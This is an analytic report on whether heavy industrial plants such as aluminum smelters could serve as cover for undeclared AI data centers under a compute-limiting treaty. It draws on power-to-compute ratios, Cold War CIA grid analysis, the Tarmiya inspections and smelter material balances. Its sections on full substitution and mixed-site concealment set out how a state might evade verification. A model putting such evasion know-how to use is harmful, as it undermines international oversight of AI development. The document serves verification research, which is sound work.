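# Aluminum Smelters, Electrolysis Plants and Steelworks as Cover for Large AI Data Centers

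## The claim that a factory could hide a large AI data center

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train AI systems and run them for users. The largest now has the capacity to use more electricity than the city of San Diego does. Few other sites use that much power, and most that do are heavy industry: aluminum smelters, which make metal by running current through a molten salt; electrolysis plants, which split water or brine to get hydrogen or chlorine; and steelworks that melt scrap with an electric arc. People who study how governments might limit AI by treaty therefore worry that a state could declare a smelter and use its power to run computers. An industrial cover story is a false claim that a site's electricity goes to a factory when some or all of it runs computers.

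No such treaty exists yet, but researchers have drafted several, most of which work by controlling chips, which inspectors can count. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) name two violations that governments would need to be able to detect in a rival country: a training run larger than the agreement allows and an unauthorized data center. They add that states are more likely to sign rules they can check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, they end up monitoring only the computers that a state has decided to show them.

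Electricity is one of the clues because every data center needs it. A modern rack of 72 Nvidia chips, a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI is a research group that assesses data centers using satellite images, permits and company documents. Wasil and colleagues suggest measuring the energy that reaches a site, estimating how much computing it could support, and comparing that with the limit. They expect the method to catch only large violations.

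Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are even more skeptical of finding data centers by their power use. A site with 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and a state that managed to train one model across twenty such sites would leave no big load to find. They would rather track the chips from manufacture onward. Their objection is a good one, but industrial cover such as an aluminum smelter still matters for a site that needs hundreds of megawatts, which is much harder to hide than one that needs 6.

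### How much computing a megawatt supports

Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's public list included 99 AI data centers, with room for 15.7 gigawatts of computers in total. The table shows the five with the most power, plus a Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The last column is calculated by simple division.

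| Data center | Power of the computers alone (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, Memphis) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
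| Horinger (Huawei, Inner Mongolia) | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

A megawatt powers about 1,200 H100-equivalents at the sites that rely on recent Nvidia chips, about 800 at Amazon's site, which uses the company's own chips, and fewer than 500 at Huawei's. An analyst who knows a site's power but not its make of chip can misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two and a half.

The table leaves out cooling, but a meter on the incoming line measures facility power, which is all the electricity the data center draws. To convert the computers' power to facility power, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. If a site draws 500 megawatts and all of it goes to a data center, between 357 and 417 megawatts reach the computers. That is enough for about 430,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents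 of recent Nvidia hardware, or 170,000 to 200,000 of Huawei's.

Epoch AI estimates that four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These estimates are of capacity, and actual consumption typically averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so a data center that draws a steady 500 megawatts may be larger than the calculation suggests.

The meaning of "large" also keeps changing. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since. With current Nvidia chips, a site matching the August 2024 record would need less than 100 megawatts of facility power. Enforcing an agreement based on a fixed amount of computing would therefore mean looking for smaller and smaller electrical loads as chips improve.

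### Patel's smelter

The best-known version of the claim comes from an October 2024 episode of the Dwarkesh podcast. The host asked Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, what China's leader would do if he came to believe that AI was a matter of sheer scale, and how the country would get a 10-gigawatt data center running. Patel thought power was the easy part, because China builds substations and power plants all the time. He recalled an estimate of 10 gigawatts of Bitcoin mining around the Three Gorges Dam alone.

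He then said he didn't think outsiders would notice, because China is building so many factories and already does so much energy-intensive refining that a gigawatt is "a drop in the bucket". He gave the example of an aluminum smelter in China, which he believed is the largest in the world and draws more than 5 gigawatts. If it stopped making metal and started making AI, he said, "I don't know if we could tell", since China could easily open ten other smelters to make up the production.

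The claim is right that neither one gigawatt of demand nor a 5-gigawatt smelter would stand out in China's total power generation. By Epoch AI's figures, 30 gigawatts is about 2.5 percent of that total, so one gigawatt is less than 0.1 percent and 5 gigawatts is about 0.4 percent. But someone looking for a hidden data center would check individual sites that draw hundreds of megawatts, and there are relatively few of those.

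The part about the smelter is more interesting because it does not depend on the size of the grid. A working smelter already has power lines and a substation, so converting it to computing would avoid building them, which is one of the things that normally give a new data center away. Patel gave no reason to think that a smelter that has stopped smelting looks the same from outside as one that is still running. He was speaking off the cuff in a long conversation about chips, and he hedged. The host concluded that Chinese AI would then have to be controlled through chips, and Scher and Thiergart reach the same conclusion.

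Researchers on verification have since made the same suggestion or a similar one, usually in a sentence or two. Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could pass off data centers as other high-energy facilities, such as power plants. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, think that a disguised industrial building on land would be an easier way to cheat than a site on the seabed, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. However, they only remark on this at the end of the paper and do not work through an example of a factory.

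### Why Epoch AI thinks secrecy is hard

Epoch AI came to nearly the opposite conclusion about a year after Patel spoke. Its reasons are cooling and people.

A 100-kilowatt rack produces too much heat in too small a space for air to remove, so a liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit, which carries it out of the building. Chillers or cooling towers then release the heat into the air. They have to stand outdoors, and a gigawatt site needs so many of them that they show up in satellite images. Epoch AI thinks a building with a row of giant chillers next to it is quite probably a data center.

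OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers in July 2025. They came from many organizations, and nobody could vet them all. Epoch AI concludes that the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project is poor because a project of this kind is substantially harder to hide from the rest of the world.

This evidence all comes from companies that were not hiding their data centers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) records 121 chillers at Colossus 2 in September 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts. The analysts could check that estimate against the 210 megawatts the owner disclosed in a stock-market filing, but a covert site would have no such filing. The rule about chillers also works better for a lone building in a Texas field than for one inside an industrial complex, where cooling equipment may have been in place for decades.

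The point about people seems stronger, but it also depends on whether the site is new or converted. Abilene was a new campus that took about two years to build. The company now called SpaceXAI filled a disused appliance factory in Memphis with 100,000 graphics processors in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. This shows that moving into an existing building can take months rather than years, which leaves less time for anyone to notice. But the company did this openly, so it isn't evidence that anyone could do it in secret. A converted smelter would also have extra witnesses in its former workers.

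### What Koopmanschap and Barten think is detectable

In July 2026, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory asked how small a data center must be before the known detection methods stop working. They assume roughly one megawatt of power for every 1,000 H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents is still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody tries to hide it. The computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but need cooling equipment normally found on a far bigger one. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten also draw on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. An unconcealed site of 100,000 H100-equivalents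 is even easier to detect.

If an operator deliberately concealed a data center, Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out its existence with full confidence, whether it held 10,000 H100-equivalents or 100,000. They do call the larger one difficult to conceal. They use chip production to set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but that would still leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, which is not a very reassuring limit.

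The evidence on electricity partly supports Patel's claim. A data center draws a large load that hardly changes between day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has counted 137 such mines in the country, some as large as 500 megawatts. The size of a load therefore cannot show that it comes from AI. Power records also require the cooperation of the utility, which a cheating state is unlikely to offer. Still, these records provide a check independent of satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may draw far more power than its stated use requires.

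It is hard to say how much of this applies to a smelter. A facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 100 megawatts, a fiftieth of what Patel had in mind. At the lower end, the sign of a data center is too much cooling for so small a building, but that is judged against offices, hospitals and shops, which nobody would compare with a smelter. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on one open-source analysis, and they describe active concealment as "under-investigated", with large uncertainty about what is possible.

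### Three cases to keep apart

Part of the disagreement comes from treating different situations as the same. Patel's smelter is a case of *full substitution*, in which the declared plant makes nothing and all the power goes to computing. The checker looks for missing shipments, because a real smelter takes in raw material and ships out metal. If neither happens, the declaration is false, regardless of how much electricity the site uses.

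At a *mixed site*, a working plant and undeclared computing share a power supply, so evidence of production does not rule out a hidden data center. A checker has to calculate the unexplained power, which is the measured electricity supply minus what the plant's verified output requires. If a plant is supplied with 1,000 megawatts, a tenth of that can power a data center of recent Nvidia chips equivalent to between 86,000 and 100,000 H100s. A checker who knows the plant's needs only to within 10 percent could therefore overlook a cluster of about the size that Koopmanschap and Barten call difficult to hide.

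A *declared neighbor* is a data center openly reported next to a heavy industrial plant. This case involves no false claim, but inspectors will need to know it well because it shows what the two kinds of facility look like side by side. An inspector who finds computers next to a smelter also has to establish whether they are the ones already reported.

### What evidence would decide it

Patel and Epoch AI largely agree about the amount of power but disagree about what an outsider can see, and much of that can be checked. If computers replaced smelting entirely, detection would depend on whether a working smelter gives off heat, gases and traffic that an idle one cannot, and on whether production figures would expose the gap if other smelters had to supply the metal. Epoch AI's case depends on the cooling for hundreds of megawatts of computers being noticeable even among the equipment of a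 large factory. If the site ran computers alongside normal production, detection would depend almost entirely on how precisely engineers can estimate the electricity needed to make a tonne of aluminum, chlorine or steel. It is quite possible that Patel is wrong that a data center could use the full power of a 5-gigawatt smelter unnoticed, but right that one could use a tenth of it.

Whether a factory could hide a data center also depends on how much access inspectors have. Patel was asking what foreigners could tell from a distance, but an inspector allowed to walk through the potrooms, the long halls where a smelter makes its metal, could see much more. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) list satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and open sources such as news reports among the ways to find hidden data centers. They expect the images and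 open sources to help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

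## Finding the load and listing the plants that could explain it

Any site that takes hundreds of megawatts from the public grid needs high-voltage lines and a substation to step the voltage down for its equipment. A search for a hidden data center can therefore start with the lines. The analyst traces them to a site, estimates how much power they can carry, lists the declared users on that part of the grid, and subtracts what they need from that capacity.

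Tracing the lines takes good aerial or satellite images. Pylons cast shadows, and in a forest the cleared strip beneath the wires is easy to follow. Cloud can hide a region on the day of a photograph, but this matters less now that satellites return so often. Underground cables and captive power stations are more lasting problems. Many smelters have a captive station, which stands beside the factory and exists mainly to supply it. The analyst may then find no line from the public grid and have to work from the station's generators and the fuel it burns. Naval reactors are even more awkward, because they need neither a power line nor trainloads of coal. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 of them, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

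The power in an ordinary three-phase line is roughly 1.7 times the voltage times the current. At 1,000 amperes, a 220-kilovolt line delivers about 380 megawatts and a 110-kilovolt line delivers half that. An analyst looking at photographs can usually judge the voltage from the size of the pylons and insulators, and the number of circuits from the number of wires, but can't see the current. Large plants also keep spare lines and transformers so that one failure does not stop production. The equipment therefore gives only an upper limit, which may be well above what the site actually draws. Finding the actual figure requires a meter or the utility's records, both of which a cheating state controls.

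The list of declared users can come from trade directories, company reports and environmental permits, or from the state's own declaration if a treaty requires one. Subtracting their demand is the step most likely to go wrong, because it takes one large, uncertain number from another. If a region uses 5,000 megawatts and the analyst knows that only to within 10 percent, the error could be as large as the demand of a 500-megawatt data center. The subtraction works much better for a single substation, where there may be only two or three customers to check. Hourly readings also help, because an arc furnace that melts one batch at a time has a very different pattern of demand from a data center or a smelter.

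### Reading the Urals grid from a magazine

The CIA tried all these methods in the 1950s to estimate how much material for nuclear weapons the Soviet Union was making, because the output of a uranium enrichment plant is proportional to the electricity it uses. The agency's economists tried to subtract ordinary consumption from total generation for whole regions. Charles Reeves, an engineer who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, tried to follow the power lines into the secret sites. Managers doubted that either method, or both together, would ever give a reliable figure.

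Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how his colleague Reeves did it. In August 1958 Reeves showed him a photograph from the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the Sverdlovsk control room where engineers ran the Urals grid. A diagram on the wall showed power stations, lines and substations. The censor had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped the edges of the photograph. Neither man knew what the symbols meant or which way was north.

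Reeves needed one power station he could recognize. He found it in the lower left corner, where the lines on a very long board joined in a pattern he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. It was the Kama hydroelectric station, which had 24 small generators. According to Soviet publications, two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation called South, near Sverdlovsk, so he could identify South and then the stations beyond it. He could also check his reading of the symbols against what a British delegation had found at two other power stations in 1957. One had five generators and the other had eight, and the boards Reeves had matched to them seemed to have five and eight dots.

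He still had to place the diagram's power lines on a map. Photographs from American balloons over the region showed the strips cleared through the forest for the lines, and the width of one strip suggested a pair of 110-kilovolt lines. Published distances were just as useful. An anniversary book on electricity in the Urals described a 102-mile line from the Nizhnyaya Tura power station "to Sverdlovsk". Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway and reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the uranium enrichment plant, instead of Sverdlovsk.

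The atomic sites appeared on the diagram as large substations that no city needed. Reeves could list the known users and see what was left, one substation at a time. He recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and about 25 photographs taken on the ground.

In April 1959 he estimated that Verkh-Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent, over seven 110-kilovolt and three 220-kilovolt lines. He put the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym at 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, and an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura at up to 100 megawatts. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh-Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura. According to Lowenhaupt, close study of the pictures showed his estimate for Verkh-Neyvinsk was only about 10 percent too high. The substations were much as Reeves had deduced,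 except for one that the magazine had cropped out.

This result, obtained from a censored photograph, suggests that a state would struggle to hide a 1,000-megawatt supply from a determined investigator. But the estimate from the U-2 pictures was also based on equipment, and nobody compared Reeves's figure with a meter reading. He also knew or suspected where the atomic sites were before he began. Ten percent of 1,000 megawatts is 100 megawatts, enough for a large data center, so Reeves's method could find a site the size of a smelter but could not show whether a tenth of its power went somewhere else.

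Starting from the power and looking for its user proved harder. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) was written partly in response to a request to find new industry south of Sverdlovsk that might explain the large power capacity there. The Urals had about 6,500 megawatts of generating capacity in all, with at least another 3,500 planned or under construction. The photo interpreters searched the cloud-free parts of the area and found no significant industry. Farther west, they followed what were probably two 110-kilovolt lines toward the town of Arti until both disappeared under cloud. There was some evidence of a chemical industry nearby, but the maps showed nothing that needed such a supply. The interpreters could conclude only that the power might have a purpose that did not appear in their sources. Modern images would probably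 have settled the matter within days, but an analyst with only the power lines to go on would have the same difficulty today.

An aluminum smelter at Kamensk-Uralsky was on the same grid. Reeves knew of a large power station there that mainly supplied the smelter, and the National Photographic Interpretation Center listed the station at 400 megawatts. The CIA's *The Soviet Aluminum Industry* (1984) put the smelter's 1982 output at 87,000 tonnes, which would have taken about 170 megawatts at the Soviet rate of consumption. The two figures are some twenty years apart, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a smelter uses all of a nearby power station's capacity just because it is the station's best-known customer.

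### Tarmiya

Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad, is a less encouraging precedent. It was designed to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones by sending a beam of charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. The process uses a great deal of electricity. Davis and Kay, who served as inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that two smaller buildings beside the main one held 132 transformers of one megawatt each.

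Before the war, no intelligence agency had worked out what Tarmiya was for. During the war, military planners thought the site might make missiles or house centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. An American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. Large air raids destroyed the site only after that. Davis and Kay call the failure to consider electromagnetic separation a major intelligence error, which independent experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also made. The United States had abandoned the method in the mid-1940s, after it got a rival process working, and few people expected anyone to return to it.

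The wiring may have made the load even harder to find. An underground line at 30 kilovolts fed the site from a major substation several kilometers away, so no tall pylons led to it. The Federation of American Scientists says that Tarmiya had no visible electrical capacity and that a 150-megawatt substation stood kilometers away. But Davis and Kay, who saw the site, report a 175-megawatt substation there, which an analyst could have found if it stood in the open. Delivering 175 megawatts at 30 kilovolts takes a current of about 3,400 amperes, so either the underground line was several cables side by side or the plant could never have drawn its full load.

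Iraq declared that Tarmiya made transformers, but the first inspectors, who arrived in May 1991, noticed a huge electrical load and many identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted that description (Thorne, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, 1992). The second team rejected Iraq's claim outright. According to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), a transformer factory needs machines for shaping metal and winding wire, and the main building plainly had none, but it had a supply of more than 100 megawatts and a system for purified, chilled water. The inspectors also had help from a defector and from veterans of the American wartime program, who studied their photographs.

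The same comparison worked for a much smaller load. At Iraq's main nuclear research center, the IAEA found one building with a 7.4-megawatt supply, far more than its size and stated purpose could justify. But a site's power supply was a poor guide to how much power it used. The inspectors concluded that Tarmiya had never operated, but Davis and Kay later reported that 8 of a planned 70 separators had been running when the bombs fell.

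Tarmiya was easy to expose once inspectors got in, because no transformer factory uses 100 megawatts. If Iraq had claimed to make aluminum, comparing the power supply with the declared purpose would have revealed nothing, because a smelter does use that much. The inspectors' other argument would still have worked, since a building without pots cannot be a smelter. From a distance, even a vague industrial label can be enough cover. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that another Iraqi nuclear site, the centrifuge factory at Furat, escaped attack because it looked like "a general industrial facility".

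### How many plants are large enough

A smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of aluminum, so it has to make about 63,000 tonnes a year to account for a steady load of 100 megawatts. The table applies that rate to the published capacities of individual smelters. It leaves out plants known to have closed and refineries that make only alumina, the white powder that smelters turn into aluminum.

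| Steady load | Aluminum needed to account for it (tonnes a year) | Smelters that large in China | Smelters that large elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 63,000 | about 110 | about 85 |
| 300 MW | 188,000 | about 70 | about 60 |
| 500 MW | 313,000 | about 55 | about 35 |

These counts are rough, especially for China. The Chinese plants counted have a combined capacity of about 35 million tonnes a year, roughly 10 million less than the country's actual capacity, so a number of large smelters must be missing. Some of the plants in the other column are probably idle. An agreement would need a proper list from each government, and the first check would be whether the plants on it add up to the national total.

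An analyst can rule out other industries faster as the load grows. A chlorine plant uses about 2.5 megawatt-hours per tonne, so it would have to make 350,000 tonnes a year to explain a load of 100 megawatts and 1.75 million to explain 500. Very few sites are that large. Hydrogen plants above 100 megawatts are recent. When the oil company Sinopec opened one with 260 megawatts of electrolyzers at Kuqa, in Xinjiang, in 2023, it was the largest in the world, and there are still so few above 300 megawatts that an analyst could check each one.

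A single arc furnace at a steelworks can draw more than 100 megawatts while melting a batch. But a works that melts scrap uses half a megawatt-hour per tonne, so it has to produce about 1.75 million tonnes a year to average 100 megawatts. To average 500, it would have to produce almost 9 million, and hardly any works of this kind come close. So when a steady load reaches 500 megawatts, the heavy industry that could explain it is nearly always an aluminum smelter.

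The list will get longer as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continues, computing that takes 500 megawatts today will take 100 in about three and a half years, and the number of smelters large enough to explain the load will rise from about 90 to almost 200.

An analyst needs to consider only the plants connected to the substation in question, not all 200 smelters. For loads this large, there will often be only one such plant. If there are none, the load needs another explanation, and the analyst has a site to ask about.

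### Could other smelters make up the metal?

Patel suggested that China could turn a 5-gigawatt smelter over to AI and open ten others to replace the aluminum. This would be harder than it sounds, because the Chinese government has limited the country's smelting capacity to about 45 million tonnes a year since 2017. Smelters there made about 44 million tonnes in 2024. A 5-gigawatt smelter would produce about 3.1 million tonnes a year, or 7 percent of that output. The other smelters had room for only about one million tonnes more, so they could not have replaced the lost aluminum by raising production.

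Ten new smelters could fill the gap, but each would be a 500-megawatt plant with its own power lines. If the old smelter were still listed as operating, the new ones would also take the country well past its cap. The government could waive its own cap, import the metal or publish a false total. The cap is still useful to a checker because Chinese companies need a quota for each plant and sometimes buy quota from one another, which leaves records that are harder to falsify than one national number.

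A smaller substitution could easily go unnoticed in the national totals. A smelter that draws 500 megawatts makes about 0.7 percent of China's aluminum, which is well within the room left under the cap, and no outsider knows Chinese production that precisely. Electricity totals are even less help. If computers took over the smelter's power and another plant drew 500 megawatts more to replace the metal, national consumption would rise by about 0.04 percent. Even Patel's 5 gigawatts would add only about as much as consumption normally grows in a month.

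Adding up the output of individual plants is better, but only if someone checks that the plants are running. The Soviet Union published only one figure for its aluminum production, 37,700 tonnes in 1937, so the CIA had to estimate production from the country's 15 smelters. Analysts worked out each plant's capacity from overhead photographs, Soviet announcements and technical specifications. They assumed that new capacity ran at 50 percent in its first year and at 90 percent after that. This is a sensible way to estimate a national total, but analysts using it would have assumed that a smelter housing computers instead of making aluminum was still producing at 90 percent of capacity.

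The assumption failed at least once. In 1980 a Soviet technical journal revealed that the Krasnoyarsk smelter, which could make roughly 800,000 tonnes a year, was running at only 75 percent of capacity. The difference between 75 and 90 percent was about 120,000 tonnes a year, or 240 megawatts at the Soviet rate of consumption. The cause was poor maintenance and a shortage of skilled workers, not diversion of power. The CIA made an exception for Krasnoyarsk because of the article, not because of anything its analysts had seen from above.

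A smelter that has stopped completely is easier to detect, because it no longer needs raw material. In the early 1980s the plant at Bratsk, in Siberia, used about 1,800 megawatts on average and received two or three trains of alumina a day, each with 50 to 60 cars. Soviet smelters kept only about 15 days' supply in stock. If the trains to such a plant stopped for a month while its power lines stayed fully loaded, extra metal from ten other smelters would not explain where the plant's electricity was going.

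## What a working aluminum smelter looks like, consumes and emits

A smelter needs the trains because it takes nearly two tonnes of alumina to make one tonne of aluminum. This ratio comes from chemistry, so it was much the same at Bratsk in the 1980s as it is at a new Chinese plant. Chemistry also sets the minimum carbon and electricity needed per tonne. A checker can use these quantities and one declared figure, such as 500 megawatts, to estimate how many trucks should pass the gate, how much waste should leave and which gases should be in the air downwind.

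### How a cell makes aluminum

Nearly all new aluminum comes from the Hall–Héroult process, which Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered independently in 1886. The process uses an electric current to remove the oxygen from alumina (aluminum oxide), because carbon can't remove it as it does from iron ore in a blast furnace. The current works only in a liquid, and alumina melts at 2,072°C, so Hall and Héroult dissolved it in molten cryolite, a fluoride of sodium and aluminum. The European Environment Agency's *Aluminium production* gives the bath's temperature as about 960°C.

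The cell, or pot, is a steel box lined with insulating brick and carbon. Large carbon blocks, the anodes, hang into the bath from above. Current enters through the anodes, crosses the bath and leaves through the carbon lining at the bottom. On the way it splits the alumina. Liquid aluminum is slightly denser than the bath, so it sinks and collects on the floor of the cell, while the oxygen combines with the carbon of the anodes and escapes as carbon dioxide:

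2 Al₂O₃ + 3 C → 4 Al + 3 CO₂

The anodes burn away from below, and workers replace each one after about four weeks. Feeders drop in small doses of alumina, and a crew siphons off the metal every one to three days. If the bath runs short of alumina, a layer of gas can form under the anode and make the voltage jump, which engineers call an anode effect. It produces two unusual gases, tetrafluoromethane and hexafluoroethane, that are useful to someone checking the site.

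The bath in a cell stays molten only because its resistance to the current generates heat, so the cell has to run day and night. If the power fails for more than four or five hours, the contents can freeze, and the cells then need expensive repairs. In December 2016 the Portland smelter in Australia lost power for more than five hours and had to cut production. Long blackouts therefore occasionally let an analyst with load records check whether a site is really a smelter. A data center can return to full load soon after the power comes back, but a smelter whose cells have frozen needs weeks or months.

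### The plant around the cells

One cell runs at a little over four volts, which is too low for a practical connection to a high-voltage grid, so smelters wire hundreds of cells in series as a potline. The same current passes through every cell, and their voltages add up to around a thousand volts. A rectifier station beside the substation supplies the direct current. Heavy aluminum conductors called busbars carry it to the cells, usually on raised supports where they cross open ground.

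The cells stand side by side in the potrooms. The current typically runs down one hall and back through its neighbor, so potrooms tend to come in parallel pairs, often close to a kilometer long. Potrooms also need a great deal of ventilation. According to *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance*, about half of the energy that smelting cells take in is lost as heat. Much of this heat rises through vents along the roof, where thermal cameras can detect it.

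Hoods over the cells collect the gases, and fans draw them through ducts to the scrubbers, where fresh alumina traps hydrogen fluoride on its surface. Filters catch the alumina, and the plant feeds it to the cells along with the fluoride, so a working smelter's scrubbers are part of its raw material supply. The scrubbers handle far more air than the chemistry requires because the hoods are not airtight. The *Aluminium factsheet* (2026) from the Joint Research Centre, the European Union's research service, puts carbon dioxide at only 1 to 1.5 percent of smelter flue gas.

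Alumina arrives through a port or railhead and goes into silos. In a separate anode plant, workers mix petroleum coke with pitch, press the mixture into blocks and bake them at 1,100 to 1,200°C for about two weeks. A casthouse turns the liquid metal into ingots or other shapes, which may leave through the same port or railhead. At Portland, a ship brings alumina about every two weeks, an enclosed conveyor several kilometers long carries it from the harbor, and most of the ingots leave by truck.

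A smelter without an anode plant may still be real. Some smelters buy their anodes ready-made, and a few still use the older Søderberg design, in which a paste of coke and pitch bakes inside the cell. The International Aluminium Institute's *Life Cycle Inventory Data and Environmental Metrics for the Primary Aluminium Industry* (2022) attributes about 5 percent of world production to Søderberg cells, and none of China's production. Both kinds of smelter still need carbon deliveries, and anyone checking can ask who supplies them.

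### How much electricity a tonne takes

Producing aluminum takes three electrons per atom, which works out to 10.73 million coulombs of electric charge per kilogram, according to DoITPoMS, a University of Cambridge teaching site for materials science. A coulomb is one ampere flowing for one second, so this equals 2,980 ampere-hours. Driving that charge through a cell takes 2.98 kilowatt-hours for every volt across it.

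Some of the current is wasted. A little of the new aluminum dissolves back into the bath and turns into alumina again, and the cell has to make it a second time. The current efficiency is the share of the current that ends up as metal in the ladle. It is usually between 85 and 95 percent, and modern cells are near the top of that range. The full formula is:

electricity in kWh per kg = 2.98 × cell voltage ÷ current efficiency

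A cell running at 4.2 volts and 94 percent current efficiency uses 2.98 × 4.2 ÷ 0.94, or about 13.3, megawatt-hours per tonne of aluminum. Each extra tenth of a volt adds about 0.3 megawatt-hours per tonne. The theoretical minimum is roughly half the total, at 6.5 to 7 megawatt-hours per tonne, but no commercial cell comes close to it because so much heat escapes.

These figures cover only the direct current that the cells use. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* reports that measure and a second one for alternating current, which adds the losses in the rectifiers and the power for fans, scrubbers and other auxiliary equipment. Both leave out the casthouse and the anode plant. A meter on the incoming line records all the power the site draws, so a checker who divides its reading by the tonnes produced will get a higher number than either measure,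 even at a plant with no hidden data center.

Fastmarkets' *LME WEEK 2016* (2016) reported the institute's 2015 averages as 12.9 megawatt-hours per tonne in China and 13.4 worldwide. These are probably direct-current figures, since 12.9 corresponds to about 4.06 volts at 94 percent efficiency, which is plausible for an average cell. The institute's later data allow a rough check on the world average. In 2019 the smelters it counted used 848 terawatt-hours, and the world made 63.7 million tonnes of aluminum, or about 13.3 megawatt-hours of alternating current per tonne. The true average must be somewhat higher, because some smelters don't report their power use.

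The Joint Research Centre gives 14.8. The 14 used for the smelter counts above is a reasonable round number between these estimates, but a checker should expect individual plants to range from about 13 to 15. China's average is probably toward the lower end, because so many of its smelters are new and large.

### A declared 500-megawatt smelter

Suppose a state declares a smelter with an average load of 500 megawatts. The smelter uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours over a year of 8,760 hours. At 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, it should make about 313,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, or 857 tonnes a day.

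The International Aluminium Institute puts the theoretical minimum of alumina at 1,889 kilograms per tonne of metal, or 591,000 tonnes a year. Alumina contains some moisture and impurities, and some is lost as dust, so about 600,000 tonnes is a sensible estimate. The reaction requires 333 kilograms of carbon per tonne of metal, but smelters use about 500 kilograms of anodes. Some of the excess burns, and some is left as stubs, called butts, which the anode plant crushes and reuses.

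The carbon lining of the cells also wears out. In the institute's 2019 survey, smelters sent 10 kilograms of old lining per tonne of aluminum to recycling and 25 to landfill. In 2015 they sent 17 to recycling and 8 to landfill, so the total rose from 25 to 35 kilograms. The institute warns that recycling happens in cycles, so figures for a single year can be misleading. The waste survey also covered only about a quarter of world production and no Chinese plants. The institute thinks global averages are still a reasonable guide to China, because Chinese smelters use the same kind of cell.

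| | Per tonne of aluminum | Per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 14 MWh | 4.38 million MWh | 12,000 MWh |
| Aluminum out | 1 t | 313,000 t | 857 t |
| Alumina in | about 1.92 t | 600,000 t | 1,650 t |
| Anodes used, including butts | 0.5 t | 156,000 t | 430 t |
| Spent cell lining out | 25–35 kg | 8,000–11,000 t | 21–30 t |

If each truck carries 30 tonnes, 55 loads of alumina arrive and 29 loads of metal leave every day. By rail, the alumina would fill about 27 wagons of 60 tonnes a day, or a 55-wagon train every second day. A coastal plant could take a 25,000-tonne ship every 15 days, much as Portland does. The plant also needs 350 to 400 anode blocks a day if each weighs a little over a tonne. If it bakes its own, about a dozen more trucks a day bring the coke and pitch.

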